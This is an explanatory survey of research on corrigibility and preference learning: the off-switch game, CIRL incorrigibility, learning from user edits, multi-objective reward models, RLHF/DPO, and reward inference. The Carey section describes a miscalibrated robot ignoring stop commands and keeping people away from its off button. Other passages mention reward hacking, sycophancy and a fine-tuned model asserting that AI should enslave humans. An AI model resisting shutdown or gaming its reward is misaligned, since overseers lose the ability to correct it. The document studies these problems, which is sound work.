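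*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) examines when a robot benefits from leaving a decision to a person. The robot has a plan but does not know U, the plan's value to the person. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the plan and let the person decide.

1. Carrying out the plan is worth E[U], the average of U under the robot's beliefs.
2. A person who knows U and makes no mistakes allows the plan if U is positive and switches the robot off otherwise. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)].
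3. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and zero. Its average is therefore at least as large as E[U] and zero, so deferring is never worse than the other two options.
4. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive and could also be negative. If it is certain of the sign, the person's decision adds nothing.

Suppose a plan is worth 4 if it is good and −6 if it is bad.

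| Probability that the plan is bad | Carry it out | Defer | Gain over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 0.06 |
| 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

In the 50% row, the best alternative to deferring is switching off. In the other rows, it is carrying out the plan, and the gain from deferring is six times the probability that the plan is bad. This gain approaches zero as the robot becomes confident in the plan. If asking takes time and attention worth 0.1 to the person, the robot should stop asking once the probability of a bad plan falls below about 1.7%.

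This result gives a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants a reason to keep its off switch working, even without a special rule requiring it. The reason disappears once the robot becomes certain, which is harmless if it became certain by learning what the person wants.

### When the person makes mistakes

People sometimes stop a good plan or allow a bad one. If the person in the table decides wrongly with probability e and the plan has a 10% chance of being bad, deferring is worth 3.6(1 − e) − 0.6e. This falls below 3, the value of acting without deferring, once e exceeds about 14%. At a 30% chance of a bad plan, the person can be wrong up to 39% of the time before the robot does better on its own. At a 1% chance, the robot does better on its own once the error rate exceeds about 1.5%. *The Off-Switch Game* reaches the same general conclusion, that the incentive to defer depends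 on the robot's uncertainty compared with the person's reliability.

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that if people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences from all their orders can serve them better than one that carries out each order literally. For example, suppose someone gives five orders about the same question, and each is independently right with probability 0.8. The majority is right about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the latest order alone.

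The advantage depends on a good model of the person. If a person's orders all reflect a feature that the robot lacks, most of them will look like errors, and the robot will overrule someone who is right. Milli and colleagues study such cases, as well as wrong assumptions about how rational the person is. They favour robots that decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience, and they investigate how a robot might detect that its model is wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues check for pushes that the robot's features explain badly. Their check could also help detect a wrong model, since a robot has less reason to overrule an order it cannot explain.

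The two kinds of mistake are also not equally harmful. Wrongly stopping a robot that carries coffee wastes a few seconds, while wrongly letting it continue may destroy a laptop. In the table, a false stop has a penalty of 4 and a false go-ahead has a penalty of 6. If the gap were much larger, deferring would be worthwhile even with a fairly careless person.

### When the robot is wrongly confident

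Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises a more serious problem with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader model in which a robot learns a person's reward by working with them. The robot uses its own beliefs to calculate the benefit of deferring to the person. If a programmer got the prior or the form of the reward wrong, the robot may have no incentive to follow a stop command when it most needs to.

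Suppose that the robot gives a harmful plan only a 1% chance of being bad, and assumes that people decide wrongly 20% of the time. Someone presses stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the plan is bad rises to

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.04.

Continuing still appears to be worth 3.6, so a robot that maximised expected reward would ignore the command. If it treated repeated commands as independent evidence, it would ignore the first three and obey the fourth. With a prior of zero, it would never obey.

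A robot can become too confident in its estimate of the weights even if its prior contains no programming mistake. This can happen if it uses a Kalman filter and receives contradictory pushes, or if it lacks a feature the person cares about. The robot then loses its incentive to defer before it has learned what the person wants.

One reply is for the robot to reserve some probability for its whole model being wrong. If it never put the chance of a bad plan below 15%, a single stop would be enough in this example, since the threshold is about 14%. But the designer has to choose that minimum, and the right value depends on the stakes and on how often people err, which the robot may also have wrong.

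Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. A simple example is a stop button that cuts the motors of a robot arm, which works whatever the robot believes about the person's weights. The robot will also obey mistaken stops, but these usually do little harm. A stop button is less effective on a system that can influence whether anyone presses it. A robot that is wrongly confident in its plan would still expect to gain by keeping people away from the button. Carey also notes that simple ways of building in a guarantee have their own difficulties.

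## Edits and rejections of language-model output

People also correct language models, usually by rewriting their output. Here the plan ξ is a piece of text, and Φ(ξ) lists measurable aspects of it, such as brevity. In one respect, an edit is better evidence than a push on a robot arm, because the person supplies the whole corrected plan. After a push, an engineer has to reconstruct that plan from a single force.

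### One edit, three changes

Suppose a model drafts an email about a late delivery. The user shortens it, deletes a caveat that the new date may slip, and softens the tone. With invented scores for brevity, caution and politeness, the draft goes from (0.3, 0.8, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.3, 0.7), so ΔΦ = (+0.5, −0.5, +0.3). If the edit is an improvement, the user's weights must satisfy

5 × brevity weight + 3 × politeness weight > 5 × caution weight.

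The table shows three explanations that fit and what each implies for two later changes to other emails. The first change adds a short warning, with ΔΦ = (−0.1, +0.4, 0), and the second adds a courteous opening, with ΔΦ = (−0.2, 0, +0.3).

| Explanation | Weights (brevity, caution, politeness) | Gain from the edit | Gain from the warning | Gain from the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity matters a lot | (1.2, 1, 0.2) | +0.16 | +0.28 | −0.18 |
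| Caution does not matter | (0.2, 0, 0.2) | +0.16 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Politeness matters a lot | (0.2, 1, 1.5) | +0.05 | +0.38 | +0.41 |

A system that settles on the second explanation will leave out warnings that the user may want.

Unlike a push, this edit can be split into separate changes. Deleting the caveat changed the scores by (+0.2, −0.5, 0), the other cuts by (+0.3, 0, 0) and the softer wording by (0, 0, +0.3). If the user could have made each change without the others, each should be an improvement. The deletion then requires a brevity weight more than 2.5 times the caution weight, which rules out the first and third rows. It doesn't distinguish (0.2, 0, 0.2) from (3, 1, 0.2), because deleting a sentence always shortens the text. The changes may also depend on each other, as the two pushes on the grocery bag did. For example, the caveat may have referred to a paragraph that the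 user had just cut.

Asking the model to regenerate its answer is a rejection, which by itself rules out very few reward weights. If the user keeps the second answer, the system gains a comparison, but because the model wrote that answer from scratch, it may differ from the first in facts, structure and length as well as in whatever bothered the user. An edit leaves most of the text unchanged, so fewer features can explain the user's preference.

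In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) measured how much features overlap in several domains. They had a language model propose features from reasons for choosing one option over another, then scored each feature's independence from the rest on a scale from 0 (redundant) to 1 (uncorrelated). The average was 0.90 for wines, 0.88 for moral dilemmas and 0.84 for films, but only 0.54 for language-model responses. The 15 features for responses, such as conciseness and emotional resonance, also captured only about 6% of the variation between responses. It therefore seems unusually hard to tell which feature of a text explains a choice.

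### Describing the preference in words

A system can infer a written description of what the user wants instead of a list of weights. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, called this framework PRELUDE. Their method, CIPHER, leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and works as follows:

1. When a request arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier requests and the descriptions stored with them.
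2. A language model merges these into one description and uses it to write a draft.
3. If the user changes little, CIPHER stores that description with the new request.
4. If the user changes a lot, the language model writes a new description that explains the edit, and CIPHER stores that instead.

The fourth step relies on the language model's prior to choose among explanations. For the delivery email, the model might write "prefers short, friendly emails", which leaves out the caveat.

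In the main tests, GPT-4 played the user for 200 rounds of summarising documents or writing emails. It preferred different formats for different sources, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles and questions and answers for film reviews. The best version of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. Systems that learned a single description of the user's preferences for all sources needed more editing on summaries than the system that learned nothing, so it matters whether a system lets preferences vary with context.

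The versions that needed the least editing did not describe users' preferences most accurately. For emails, the version that needed the least editing had a total edit distance of 8,391 tokens (words or parts of words), and its description was closest to the right preference in 36% of rounds, compared with 25% for guessing. The most accurate version was right in 49% of rounds but needed 12,634 tokens of editing. The editing totals varied a lot between runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but a fall in editing is clearly weak evidence that a system has understood why people edit. When three people edited according to a preference they were given, 60% of CIPHER's summaries needed no changes, compared with 77% for a system that had been told the preference.

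An advantage of a written description is that the user can read it and object. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this check with 899 people, who each made 20 choices about either moral dilemmas or films. Some saw what the system had inferred from each choice, such as that they liked humour, and could remove the inference or change its strength. The system then used a Gaussian prior centred on their answers. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices the system had not seen.

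| Change to the system | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named features instead of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| People can also remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| People can also change an inference's strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The answers helped most when the system had seen few choices. For films, people preferred the profile that used their removals even though it predicted their choices no better. People's approval of a description is therefore a poor test of its accuracy. The experiment used choices between options, so editing may give different results.

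### Reward models with several scores

To train a language model on preferences, developers often first fit a reward model, a network that gives higher scores to the answers people prefer. Most reward models give a single score, which hides the trade-offs behind it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which predicts 19 separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It learns them from datasets in which raters scored each attribute.

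The weights come from a second source, a small network that reads the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that sum to one. The network can therefore give safety a large weight when a prompt invites unsafe answers and a small one when the prompt is a mathematics question. The researchers trained it on pairs of answers, using the probabilistic choice formula.

Most attribute scores rose with length, so with nonnegative weights the total would have favoured long answers. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This relies on the normative assumption that length should not raise the total through other attributes. The assumption probably helps on average, but it will be wrong for questions where a longer answer is more helpful.

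ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers first. A single-score model with the same underlying network scored 83.6. But the benchmark checks only the ranking, which many different weight settings can produce.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains models to describe a language model's internal activity in words, shows how similarly different rewards can rank outputs. It applied different rewards to the same 30,000 inputs, each with eight candidate outputs, and recorded which pair of outputs each reward would select for training. Rewards that combined the same components in slightly different proportions selected very similar pairs. Changing the components had a much larger effect, with agreement falling to 60% in one comparison and 14% in another. Inferring a reward's components from such pairs would therefore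 be far easier than inferring their exact weights.

Weights are even harder to recover when attributes improve together. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) builds its theory on the assumption that better answers tend to score higher on several attributes at once. It is then hard to tell from comparisons how much each attribute contributed to a preference, the same problem that arose with pushes in the laptop and phone example. Letting the weights vary with the prompt adds more unknowns, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lets them vary with the pair of answers as well. Each comparison would then have its own weights and provide only one inequality about them, unless something links the weights across comparisons, as ArmoRM's small network does.

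### Weights fitted to a written constitution

In the most detailed recent test, *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long document about how they should behave, into 329 separately scored items. They used 89 of these in experiments. Three smaller models, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, each scored a set of answers on the items and ranked the answers using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted weights to each model's rankings.

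The constitution discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, about zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma may have favoured sycophantic answers, or those answers may have had some other merit that the items measured badly. We can't tell which from the weight alone. The researchers could still correct the weight, either by penalising sycophancy or by requiring weights of at least zero on desirable items and at most zero on undesirable ones. These limits work like the ban on negative uprightness weights in the cup example.

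To test whether the weights controlled behaviour, the researchers changed some of them, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and trained the models on those answers. Shifting weight from liberal to conservative arguments made answers more conservative, including on topics left out of training. A larger weight on helpfulness made answers more helpful and more harmful. A penalty on sycophancy made a model's rating of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like it.

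The list of items also protected against some bad data. One item measured whether a model treated men and women differently, but no item recorded which group benefited. When the researchers added gender stereotypes to the preference labels, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the models trained with them, while the itemised reward passed on little of it. Missing features usually make a learner misinterpret people's preferences, but here they kept it from learning a harmful one.

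Adjusting reward weights does not always work well. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models wrote formal descriptions of business processes, and the reward combined three kinds of quality. Putting more weight on pragmatic quality raised it by 0.023 for a Qwen model but lowered syntactic quality by 0.079. For a Llama model, reweighting failed completely.

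Successful steering shows that the fitted weights affect the trained model, but not that they match the raters' trade-offs. A direct test would use simulated raters with known weights to rank real answers, then check whether the fit recovers those weights.

### Staying close to a reference model

Once developers have a reward, they usually train the language model to increase it without departing too far from a reference model, often the model they started with. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the new model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the same for the reference model. For each prompt, training maximises

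Σ π(y|x)·r(x, y) − κ Σ π(y|x)·ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the relative entropy between the two models' answers, the measure used earlier for shares of weight, and κ sets how heavily it counts. (Most papers call this coefficient β, which here stands for a person's reliability.) The solution takes three steps:

1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. So r(x, y) − κ ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] has the same value, C(x), for every answer.
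2. Rearranging gives π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/κ)·exp(−C(x)/κ).
3. The probabilities must sum to one, so exp(C(x)/κ) = Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/κ). Therefore

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/κ) / Z(x).

Suppose the reference model leaves out the caveat in 20% of emails, and the learned reward is 1 higher without it. The new model leaves it out in 23% of emails if κ = 5, 40% if κ = 1 and 93% if κ = 0.25. If the reward is the same for both versions, the share stays at 20%. The reference model therefore determines the relative probabilities of answers with equal reward, much as the starting weights determine what the corrections leave unspecified in a minimal-change update. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

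### A shift for each prompt

The first step of the derivation also expresses the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = κ ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + κ ln Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to train a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The method, DPO, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the other, with both measured against the reference model.

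The same cancellation limits what comparisons can reveal. Add any function of the prompt, f(x), to the reward. The difference between two answers' rewards stays the same:

[r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

People's choices therefore have the same probabilities. The best model is also unchanged, because the factor exp(f(x)/κ) appears in both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) points out that a set of candidate rewards can thus reproduce people's choices exactly without containing the true reward.

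Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change which answer to that prompt scores highest, but it matters when a system compares scores across prompts, for example by applying one threshold to all of them. Suppose a system refers any answer with a reward below 0.5 to a human expert, and two answers to a medical question have rewards of 0.3 and −0.5. The system refers both. Adding 2 to every reward for that prompt fits the same comparisons equally well, but the system would then send either answer without review. Ratings on a fixed scale, like those behind ArmoRM's attribute scores, can determine the constant if raters use the scale the same way for every prompt.

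### Old behaviour and old parameters

The penalty keeps what the new model writes close to what the old one writes, which is different from keeping the network's parameters close to their old values. (Engineers also call these parameters weights, but they are not reward weights.) For example, suppose a toy model has two parameters, a and b, and the log-odds of including a caveat are a × b. The old model has a = 4 and b = 0.5.

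| Parameters (a, b) | Distance from the old parameters | Emails with a caveat | Relative entropy from the old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.5) | 0 | 88% | 0 |
| (0.5, 4) | 4.95 | 88% | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 0.5 | 50% | 0.43 |

The second model behaves identically despite having very different parameters, while the third behaves quite differently even though its parameters moved only a tenth as far. Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of similar reward weights, because when κ is large, even a drastic change in reward barely changes what the model writes.

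The penalty measures behaviour only on the prompts used in training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) notes that developers do not know which prompts people will send and have to approximate them with a dataset. Because the same parameters produce all of a model's answers, its behaviour can stay nearly the same on that dataset and change elsewhere. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite an example of such a change, in which researchers fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and it then asserted that AI should enslave humans. In their view, such results look strange because nothing in a parameter update reflects human ideas of a reasonable inference.

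### Training on edits

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) follows up CIPHER by training the language model itself. An edit can serve as an example to imitate, a comparison in which the edited text is preferred to the draft, or a penalty measured by how much the user changed.

To justify the second use, they assume that users are more likely to edit y into y′ than the reverse, in proportion to how much more probable y′ is under the best model. A pair of texts can arise in two ways, since the reference model may write either one and the user may change it into the other. The odds that y′ is the edited version are then

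[π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] × [π*(y′|x)/π*(y|x)] = exp([c(x, y) − c(x, y′)]/κ),

where π* is the best model and c is the expected amount of editing. The reference probabilities cancel when we substitute the formula for the best model, with −c as the reward. What remains is the usual choice formula.

This reward measures how much the user types, which may not match what they care about. Changing "will" to "may" in the delivery email replaces one word but could matter more than rewriting the greeting.

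Misra and colleagues trained a Llama model on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails, with another language model simulating the user. Thorough users fixed everything they disliked, while partial users fixed only some of it each time. The table shows how much a thorough user later edited the responses, relative to their length, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, thorough users | Summaries, partial users | Emails, thorough users | Emails, partial users |
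|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Compare it with the draft (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitate and compare | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation treats the edited text as ideal, so on summaries it learned almost nothing from partial users, whose edits left many faults in place. DPO compares the edited text with the draft and assumes only that the edited text is better. It did better than imitation with partial users, but on summaries from thorough users it did worse than no training. The DPO models also tended to repeat themselves up to the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the output. No method was best in all four columns. The researchers did not test training on the editing cost, and no people took part.

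### Inferring a model's objective from its outputs

Researchers can also infer the reward behind a trained model's answers. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) took models they had trained to be less toxic and paired each model's output with the original model's output for the same prompt. They treated the trained model's output as preferred and used a linear reward over features of the text, with a Gaussian prior centred on zero. They updated the posterior in five rounds, using each round's result as the next round's prior.

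The posterior narrowed with every round, and the rewards became more accurate. To test them, the researchers trained the original model on the average inferred reward. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The trained model's answers went off topic, repeated themselves or broke off. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. On a separate helpfulness task, the inferred reward picked the preferred answer about 73% of the time.

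A narrowing posterior is weaker evidence here than it appears, because Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior with a separate variance for each weight. This saves computation but cannot record that the data determine only the sum of two weights. In the laptop and phone example, with prior variances of 1, each weight kept a standard deviation of 0.71. If the pushes fixed the sum to within 0.1, the closest approximation of this form, by the measure they use, would give each weight a standard deviation of about 0.10, as if both were nearly known. Success in training is better evidence, though it requires only a reward that leads to the right behaviour.

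The models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers knew the true reward because they had used it in training. An auditor of a model with an unknown objective could not compare an inferred reward with the true one. Access to the model's probabilities would help. If training had reached the optimum derived above, κ ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] would give the reward for each answer up to an unknown shift for each prompt. The scale would also be unknown if the developer did not disclose κ.
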